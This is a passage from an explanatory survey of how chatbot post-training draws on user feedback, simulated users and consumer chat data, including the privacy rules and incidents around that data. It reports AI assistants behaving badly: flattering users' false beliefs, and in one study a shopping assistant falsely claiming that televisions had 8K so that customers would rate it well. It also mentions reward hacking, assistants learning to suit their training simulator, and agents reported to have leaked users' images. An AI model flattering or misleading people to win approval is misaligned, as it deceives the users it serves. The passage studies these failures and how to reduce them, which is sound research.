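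Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop them becoming more common. In the business plan example, a penalty of 0.2 would keep flattery at 10%. The developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could also ask for the rating later, once the user knows how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant and simulated customers. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8.

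When a Llama model was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the assistant claimed that two did. When simulated customers saw the result of their purchase before rating, the assistant learned to admit that none of the televisions had 8K. Satisfaction and benefit then rose together, and this version also did better in a study with human participants.

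Shopping suits the method because the outcome is quick and easy to check. To check advice on a marriage or a career, a developer would have to wait years or trust a simulation. OpenAI first responded to the incident by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is easier to collect than such outcomes but can also mislead. People may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them. Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later, but the reward still made the model less helpful.

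### Testing for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, let volunteers try the model before launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are good evidence that training can reduce sycophancy as OpenAI measures it. But if the grader used for testing resembles the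 one used in training, both may miss the same kinds of flattery.

Anthropic used its logs to find sycophancy in Claude but trained on invented conversations. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

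Anthropic used the ways people pushed back to create synthetic relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved in other areas too. The test used real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so the ratings affected which conversations were in the test. A bias towards flattery does much less harm there than it would in a reward. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed.

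Training against sycophancy can also go too far. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses.

Outside tests of current models show mixed results. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Llama model abandoned between 47% and 73% of its correct answers under pressure, depending on the language and the test. A Qwen model abandoned about 64% in English but only 10% to 25% in Japanese, and a GPT model mostly kept its correct answers. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models now score close to zero for sycophancy on older tests, which check whether a model echoes opinions, retracts correct answers or accepts false premises. On a newer test of personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted the user's framing in half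 of a small sample of cases where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong.

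## CollabLLM and UserLM: replacing the user with a model

Williams and colleagues could let a model practise encouraging drug use because none of its users were real. Simulated users also reply within seconds, and a developer can run thousands of conversations with them before releasing a model, without reading anyone's private messages. The developer can repeat a conversation with a different answer from the model, which isn't possible with a recording. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded reply such as "yes" or "that one" may make no sense once the agent asks a different question.

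### A simulated user's instructions

Most simulated users are assistant models with instructions to play a person. For the invented session about the sales report, the instructions might be:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Hidden goal | The whole team has each day's final sales totals by the next morning |
| Persona | A busy programmer who writes short messages |
| Revealing information | Start by asking only for a faster report. Say who reads it only if the agent asks or leaves someone out |
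| Change of plan | If the report still takes more than 30 seconds, ask for an overnight email instead |
| Stopping | End when the email goes to the whole team, or after eight messages |

The simulator, playing a programmer, asks for a faster report. One agent rewrites the database query and says the report now takes forty seconds. That is still too slow, so the simulator asks for the report to be emailed overnight. The agent sets up an email to the programmer alone, then adds the rest of the team when the simulator asks. The simulator ends the conversation, and a program checks the recipients and the totals.

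A second agent begins by asking who reads the report and when. The simulator replies that the team reads it each morning, so the agent sets up the email at once and the change of plan never happens. Nobody could have measured the value of the second agent's question from a log of the first conversation.

The rule for revealing information largely determines how hard the task is. If the simulator revealed its whole goal in the first message, both agents would probably succeed immediately, and the test wouldn't distinguish between them. Laban and colleagues' split-task simulator had a stricter rule of revealing at most one new fact per turn.

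### CollabLLM: scoring an answer by what follows

Most post-training rewards the next answer alone. A clarifying question solves nothing by itself, so it tends to score badly even when it would save the user several corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each answer by how the rest of the conversation might go. For an answer y to a history x, from a user with hidden goal g, their *multiturn-aware reward* is

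$$\mathrm{MR}(y\mid x,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[R^*(x,y,f\mid g)\right]$$

Here f is a possible continuation of the conversation, and P gives the probability of each one. To estimate the average, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation runs on for a few turns, several times over. The score for a whole conversation c is

$$R^*(c\mid g)=S(c,g)-\min(\lambda n,1)+E(c)$$

S measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, n is the number of tokens the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each token. E is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engages the user.

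In one CollabLLM example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Plain Llama wrote the code at once, assuming among other things that it should convert everything to lower case and drop common words. The trained model first asked which word-splitting tool the user wanted and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. In an illustration with invented numbers, conversations starting from the code average 0.25 for the task, 2,000 tokens and 0.3 for engagement, while those starting from the question average 0.75, 1,500 tokens and 0.7. With a token penalty λ of 0.0002, the reward is 0.25 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.15 for the code and 0.75 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.15 for the question.

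Wu and colleagues used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they built conversations from the top-scoring answer at each turn. For Direct Preference Optimization, they paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They then trained further on-policy, with the simulator continuing the conversations. The tasks were to help a user write a document, solve a coding problem or solve a hard maths problem. The table compares plain Llama, Llama with instructions to ask questions, and the on-policy version trained on preference pairs:

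| Measure | Plain Llama | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but that is a relative figure. The gains over the better baseline are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Interactivity rose much more, which is less surprising because the training directly rewards engagement.

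In the document task, the researchers varied how many turns ahead the simulation ran. Looking one to three turns ahead worked better than scoring the answer immediately, even when the immediate score used the same measures. Two turns gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

The habit of asking questions also carried over to a new task. After training on code alone, the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions about a text, compared with 16.3% for plain Llama. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%.

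Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. They report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people spent 10.4% less time with it than with plain Llama. Among those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for plain Llama. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. Even so, the study is good evidence that what a model learns from a simulated user can be useful to real people.

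### UserLM: learning to write like a user

GPT-4o-mini was trained to be a helpful assistant, so when it plays the user it still writes complete, orderly messages and accepts suggestions readily. Naous and colleagues at Microsoft Research therefore trained a model, UserLM, on messages typed by real users.

UserLM's training data came from 343,951 English conversations in WildChat. GPT-4o summarised each user's overall goal without the details. From that goal and the conversation so far, UserLM learned to predict each user message and, after the assistant's last answer, a special marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with three user messages therefore yields four training examples, and the whole set yielded about 1.05 million.

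The researchers started from a Llama model that had only learned to continue text, which worked better than starting from a trained assistant. They compared the 8-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o playing a user:

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
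| Likelihood of human authorship, according to a detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | |
| Keeps to the goal when the assistant suggests another topic | 71.0% | 94.7% | |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |

In the fourth test, the simulator asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. When GPT-4o was the simulator, it usually stopped acting as the user and tried to answer the question itself.

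Naous and colleagues next tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and Python problems, with ten conversations for each. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM paraphrased more than GPT-4o, and its conversations varied more in length, from 2.1 to 6.7 turns compared with 4.0 to 5.4.

But some of the 17-point drop may have little to do with how people write. UserLM passed on about 76% of the information in the original task, while GPT-4o passed on 84.7%. UserLM also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users leave things out and add requirements too, but nobody gave these problems to real users. Without a human score to compare with the 57.4%, the drop doesn't show that UserLM is the more realistic simulator.

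### What assistants write in the user's place

Shekkizhar and colleagues had assistants continue conversations in the user's role, without instructing them to play a person. Few reacted to the answer, and each model family failed differently. Across five tests, Qwen3.5 models repeated the original question in 78.5% of cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss models copied the assistant's answer in 70.2%, and GLM-4.7 continued planning as the assistant in 43.0%.

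GLM-4.7 could write genuine follow-ups but rarely did so unprompted. When the researchers cut off the end of the assistant's answers to maths problems, its share of genuine follow-ups rose from 1.0% to 55.0%, often because it asked for the rest. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at zero.

They then applied the CollabLLM method to a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 5,000 multi-turn examples made from 200 maths problems. Training covered only the assistant's answers, yet the model became better at writing the user's side:

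| Measure | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths accuracy | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |
| Genuine follow-ups, following instructions | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Genuine follow-ups, science questions | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Genuine follow-ups, real health conversations | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's follow-ups most but made it worse at maths, while reinforcement learning produced smaller gains without harming its maths. The result suggests that practice in long conversations teaches a model something about how users respond. It comes from one small model, though, and the study didn't test whether writing better follow-ups makes a model more helpful.

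### Synthetic conversations at scale

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published the most about how they generate multi-turn data. Their pipelines typically generate a set of tools and a task, have one model play the user and another the agent, and keep the conversations that pass a check. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes such a pipeline for a model with a trillion parameters. Each task has a scoring guide, which a language model uses to choose the conversations to train on, according to Kimi's own summary.

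The user's goal again stays hidden. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) selects functions that work together and writes a user goal to fit them, separate from the words the user would type. A third model simulates the tools by inventing their output. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses the same three roles to prepare models for reinforcement learning and treats the simulated tool as the part that needs the most care. Connecting the agent to working software removes the need to simulate tools. *Let It Flow* (2025) covers both single-message and multi-turn requests, each with one tool or several.

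Some pipelines simulate users who change their requests. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one simulator for complex single tasks and another whose users refine their requirements and ask follow-up questions after seeing intermediate results. A model trained on this data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, scored 60 points on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. But τ²-bench also uses simulated customers, so the score is weak evidence of how real people would fare with the model.

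*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its prompts for training search and coding agents came from the internet or from models rather than from user interactions. The coding tasks ran in tens of thousands of working software environments, built from problems and fixes on GitHub. An agent built another 1,827 environments for general tasks, along with the requests to go with them.

By September 2026 DeepSeek was also using real complaints, though from its own staff. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), employees submit bad answers and failures, which the pipeline turns into new one-message and multi-turn tasks. One agent builds the environment and its tests, and removes anything that gives away the solution. Several others attempt the task, and another checks their work for errors and opportunities for reward hacking. The model can then attempt these realistic problems many times.

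Synthetic data may still misrepresent how people begin a session. *PersonaForge* reports that 75.9% of 16,000 real agent sessions had more than one user message, and that those sessions had a median of ten, whereas much synthetic tool-use data starts from a complete request. Verification can add another bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers keep only the conversations that pass it. Confusing users probably cause more failures, so this filter may remove the conversations from which an agent could learn to handle such users.

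### Simulated customers beside real ones

Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with people. In each task, a customer asks an agent for something, such as a change to a flight booking or shop order, and a program checks the database afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

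| Study | Share of customer messages that | Simulated | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (GPT-4o as customer) | are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| | are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| | express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| | switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | are polite | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| | ask a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |

People might open with a vague request for help with a return, while simulators tended to give a full name, email address and order number at the start. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, success rates and satisfaction ratings into a similarity score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

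Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports a wider gap, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer. However, it gives the same 63.6% for people while naming a newer agent, GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human result, part of the wider gap could come from the better agent.

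Simulators underestimate success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, people in the United States succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks where simulated customers had always failed, but in only 39.0% of those where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this is a statistical effect, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each, and a fresh set of simulated runs would also have moved towards the average.

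The differences between groups of people are harder to explain away. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4%, and the simulator's results matched the second group's less closely. In a sample of failed conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated ones but 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the user had more often misunderstood or left something out. An agent trained only with such simulators would get too little practice at preventing misunderstandings.

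Asking a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, its similarity score over 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. UserLM scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it included nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did. It had learned from WildChat to write like a chatbot user, which didn't prepare it well to follow a detailed brief for playing a customer.

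The participants were role-playing, with no real order or flight at stake, so real customers may be even less patient. The program's verdicts also don't reliably indicate satisfaction. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes.

### Do the gains reach people?

An unrealistic simulator can still teach an assistant something useful. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much realism matters by training copies of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, much like UserLM. They tested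 the assistants on WildBench and with 283 people, who wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better answer at each turn.

| Simulator used in training | Wins over the original assistant, WildBench | Wins over the original assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real first message | 59.9% | |
| Model playing users with varied personas | 61.3% | |
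| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People saw no overall improvement in the assistant trained with the role-playing model. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both the original and the role-play version (57.3%). Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench figure to 75.0%.

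The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had partly learned to suit that simulator. It scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-playing simulator and 82.5 with the fine-tuned one.

This is some of the clearest support so far for the real-trace hypothesis, because the two main versions differed only in whether the simulator had learned from real people. On WildBench, the benefit was largest in creative writing and role-play. There was no significant difference in maths or coding, where the built-environment hypothesis still fits better. The human study covered only writing. Suh and colleagues also used a small assistant, so larger models might gain less.

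The result also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which trained a model with a role-playing simulator and still pleased people. The two studies used similar writing tasks but different models and rewards. CollabLLM compared the finished work with a reference, which may have kept the model from exploiting its simulator. It also asked people to rate an assistant over a whole conversation, whereas choosing between two answers at every turn could undervalue a question that helps later.

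The evidence is less direct for agents that use tools. Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and the private notes people wrote for *ThoughtTrace*. They also taught it 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as judging the answer by unstated criteria, gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments and with each of nine unfamiliar simulators.

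Phan and colleagues gained a little more by using the simulator's private reasoning about each answer. A coach model turned this reasoning and the simulator's next message into short notes, and the agent learned from token scores calculated with the notes in context, as in self-distillation. The agent's success with unfamiliar simulators is encouraging, because in Suh and colleagues' experiment the assistant that performed best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred. But all nine of Phan and colleagues' test users were models, and Suh and colleagues tested chat, where users can see the whole answer, rather than an agent whose work is hidden from them.

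## Anthropic's 2025 terms: who supplies the traces

Suh and colleagues trained their best simulator on WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats. A company that wants newer conversations, or records of agents at work, depends mostly on its own customers, so its terms of service partly determine what it trains its models on. Until Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it trained Claude on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in, with a few exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review.

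### The choice put to Claude's users

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on August 28, 2025, Anthropic asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their data. The choice also covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when used through those accounts. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users saw a pop-up window. They originally had until September 28 to decide, but Anthropic moved the deadline to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude.

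If users agree, Anthropic can keep their data for five years. If they refuse, the older 30-day limit still applies. The new terms cover only chats and coding sessions that users start or resume after accepting them. They don't apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including API access through Amazon or Google. Anthropic explains elsewhere that business customers can still supply traces by joining its Development Partner Program or sending feedback on an answer.

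Anthropic justified the change by saying that real conversations would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats. The announcement includes no measurements to support either claim. The second is easier to believe without them, because a classifier needs examples of harmless chats to learn not to flag them, and customers supply many.

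### Objections to the pop-up

The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised the design of the window, which had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small switch for training that was already on. Someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work would have agreed to training without deciding to. The Decoder argued that this breaks the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

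That argument is strongest if Anthropic relies on consent. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that the new policy also cites a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI benefits society. The GDPR treats legitimate interests as a separate legal basis, which a company can use unless the person's own interests outweigh them, so the design of the switch may not settle whether the training is lawful. The design still affects whose conversations are in the data, which includes people who never noticed the switch as well as people who wanted to help.

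### What a stored conversation contains

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on the entire conversation, any custom style or preferences, and data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. It doesn't train on incognito chats. It also excludes raw content from connectors, which let Claude read from outside services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat.

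This exclusion protects documents that may belong to other people, but it can leave traces incomplete. Suppose a user asks Claude to summarise a contract stored on Google Drive, then complains that the summary has the wrong end date. The stored trace would contain the request, the summary and the complaint, but not the contract. A model trained to imitate the summary would learn to state dates it had no way of knowing. The complaint would also be hard to use, because neither a reward model nor a rewriter could check which date was right. Anthropic would have to drop such examples or train only on the parts that make sense without the document, and it hasn't published how it handles them.

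According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company also removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before using the chat, and filters or obscures sensitive data. If removing the link also separates one person's chats from each other, it rules out methods such as Jin and colleagues' personas, which need several conversations from the same user.

Anthropic may still train on some conversations from users who opt out. If a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for enforcing its rules. The traces from people who opted out are therefore limited to conversations they felt strongly enough to rate or that a classifier flagged as suspicious, which makes them a poor sample of what those people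 normally do.

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that turning the setting off removes a user's stored chats from future training runs, but not from runs already under way or from finished models. OpenAI says only that *new* conversations won't be used after someone opts out.

### Defaults at other companies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that after Anthropic's change, all six train on consumers' chats by default but typically exclude business customers' data. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot.

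The companies' own pages describe these rules for the main assistants and coding tools:

| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Used if the user allows it; the switch was already on in the 2025 pop-up | Not used, apart from the partner programme and feedback |
| ChatGPT | Used unless the user opts out | Not used unless the organisation opts in |
| Gemini | Used while the Keep Activity setting is on | Not used without the customer's permission |
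| GitHub Copilot | Used unless the user opts out | Not used |
| Cursor | Used if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations. The setting is on by default, even for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. People using the API's Playground supplied the prompts for InstructGPT, but OpenAI now excludes API data by default. Customers can choose to share it in several ways, including by giving feedback in the Playground. Organisations can also share their test data, fine-tuning data or ordinary API traffic, and can decide this for each project.

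Google explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that human reviewers read some conversations, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI's labellers did similar work in 2022, but Google's reviewers can see a real exchange instead of a lone prompt. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. In November 2024, Google described the activity setting as on by default for adults.

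Google also treats feedback from business users differently than Anthropic does. If an employee rates an answer in the business version of Gemini, Google may use the rating to fix bugs and track satisfaction, but not to train the generative models behind that service.

The most recent change was to GitHub Copilot's rules. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on March 25 that GitHub would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from April 24 unless users opted out. The data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the repository, how the programmer moves around it, and which suggestions they accept or modify. GitHub says it doesn't take code that is merely stored in private repositories ("at rest"), but private code can become training data once a programmer uses Copilot on it.

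Cursor collects a similar range when Privacy Mode is off. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lists code, prompts and editor actions among the data Cursor may store and train on. Editor actions are valuable because they can show whether a programmer kept an edit, which Cursor needs to know for its live training.

### Whose sessions are missing

These rules change the prompt distribution before any researcher has filtered a single conversation. Let q(z) be the share of real use that comes from group z, and s(z) the share of that group's sessions the company may train on. The group's share of the training data is then

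$$t(z)=\frac{q(z)\,s(z)}{\sum_{z'}q(z')\,s(z')}$$

With invented numbers, the effect might be:

| Group | Share of real use | Sessions available | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 50% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Consumers with confidential material | 10% | 50% | 11.9% |
| Other consumers | 40% | 90% | 85.7% |

Business sessions, which make up half of real use, have almost vanished from the data, and the last group has more than doubled its share. A developer who knew these rates could restore the original proportions by giving each business session 45 times the weight of one from the last group. But out of a million sessions, 10,000 from companies willing to share would then represent 500,000, and those companies probably differ from the ones that refuse. Weighting also can't correct for a group that shares nothing.

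The gap may be smaller than the example suggests, because people also do paid work through personal accounts. A freelance programmer on Claude's Max plan can supply full working sessions. But large organisations' internal systems, approval procedures and old private code are much less likely to appear. GitHub also excludes repositories owned by enterprises.

Opting out probably skews the data. A lawyer, a therapist or a programmer whose client has forbidden sharing has more reason to refuse than someone asking for a recipe. People who understand these settings may also know more about how the models work, and so write better corrections. This is hard to check, since the companies' policy pages give no opt-out rates and outsiders can't compare the conversations of users who opt out with those of users who don't.

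Companies also differ in their age rules. King and colleagues found that Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, that Microsoft accepts them but doesn't train on their chats, and that Google trained on teenagers' data only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI stated no separate rule for users aged 13 and over, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably train on those chats by default. Two companies with equally good methods could therefore learn quite different things about how a 15-year-old asks for help with homework.

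### Employees and paid participants

A company can fill some of these gaps with data from people whose permission is easier to get, such as employees. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began training on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot in the year before its 2026 announcement, and said it would add interactions from its own staff. Employees do the kind of professional work that the consumer data lacks, on large shared codebases.

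GitHub reports that the employees' data brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several languages, and argues that data from a wider public would extend them. This fits the real-trace hypothesis, but GitHub gave no figures and described no comparison with the same amount of other training data. Acceptance rates can also rise because a model shows fewer or safer suggestions, as Cursor's Tab did. Employees of one company also share its tools and coding conventions, so their sessions may be less varied than the same number of sessions from a wider public.

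Anthropic also names crowd workers and datasets licensed from other businesses among its sources of training data. Paid participants can record things that ordinary logs don't contain, such as the private notes on each answer that people wrote for *ThoughtTrace*. But they know someone is studying them, so they may finish conversations that a customer would have abandoned and explain their complaints more carefully.

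### Three incidents in 2026

A user's permission covers a particular company and purpose, and three incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether data stays within such limits.

The first concerned Cursor during its acquisition by SpaceX. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported in October that engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX's AI unit. Cursor's staff took the possibility that confidential data was used in training seriously enough to investigate, but an investigation alone does not establish that it was.

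In *Privacy and data*, Cursor says that Privacy Mode stops anyone from training on code in its editor. It does not say whether the setting also stops SpaceX's AI unit from training on Grok Bot data, only that Grok Bot is a separate product with "its own data flows". A customer who switched on Privacy Mode in the editor could easily assume that it also covered Grok Bot.

In the second case, Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on October 12. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). A buyer then won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced the result in December and said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts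 and data of people under 18. Intimate conversations could be valuable for training, but users have reason to object to the transfer even if the buyer never trains on their chats, because they confided in a different company.

The third incident may not have involved training data. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026), a Scripps News report from September 29, combined news of the leak with advice on keeping chats out of AI training. According to the headline, AI agents leaked the images, but that doesn't establish that the images had been in a training set. An agent could also expose images from ordinary storage, and opting out of training would not prevent that, because the chats stay in the user's history until the user deletes them. OpenAI then normally erases them within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats it has already separated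 from the account.

Data can also reach people without a leak. King and colleagues cite reporters who found that contractors reviewing chats for Meta routinely saw identifying details. The reporters themselves identified at least one user from chats they were shown. Removing names only partly helps, because a conversation that mentions someone's illness, workplace and family may still identify them.

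### Synthetic prompts with a privacy guarantee

One technical answer is to replace users' prompts with invented ones that have a similar distribution. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write such prompts, so that annotators work only with those. Language models sometimes memorise their training text and could reproduce a customer's message word for word, so Yu and colleagues used *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result.

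Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a generator. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Suppose a result has a 1% chance of occurring when your prompt is not in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding your prompt can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, so anyone who sees the result learns little about whether your prompt was included. If ε is 6, the limit is about 400 times the original chance, which is a much weaker guarantee. Real attacks may fall far short of the limit, but a promise of differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

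The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the real prompts, using a form of training that limits and blurs the influence of each one.
2. Have this model generate a large number of synthetic prompts.
3. Sort the synthetic prompts into clusters of similar requests. Match each real prompt to its nearest cluster, add random noise to the counts, and select synthetic prompts in the resulting proportions.
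4. Have annotators or a stronger model answer or compare answers to the selected prompts, and use the results for ordinary post-training.

In step 1, each prompt i in a batch of B would normally push the model's weights in a direction $g_i$, its gradient. Private training uses this average instead:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

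The minimum shrinks any gradient longer than C, so an unusual prompt can't dominate the batch. The last term adds random noise, scaled by σ, to hide its remaining influence. A larger σ gives a smaller ε but a worse generator.

Step 3 corrects the proportions of topics in the synthetic prompts. If 10% of the synthetic prompts are recipe requests but only 4% of the real ones are, the selection drops most of the extra recipe requests. Counting uses the real data again, which adds to the privacy loss. Generating more prompts in step 2 adds no further loss because the generator is already private.

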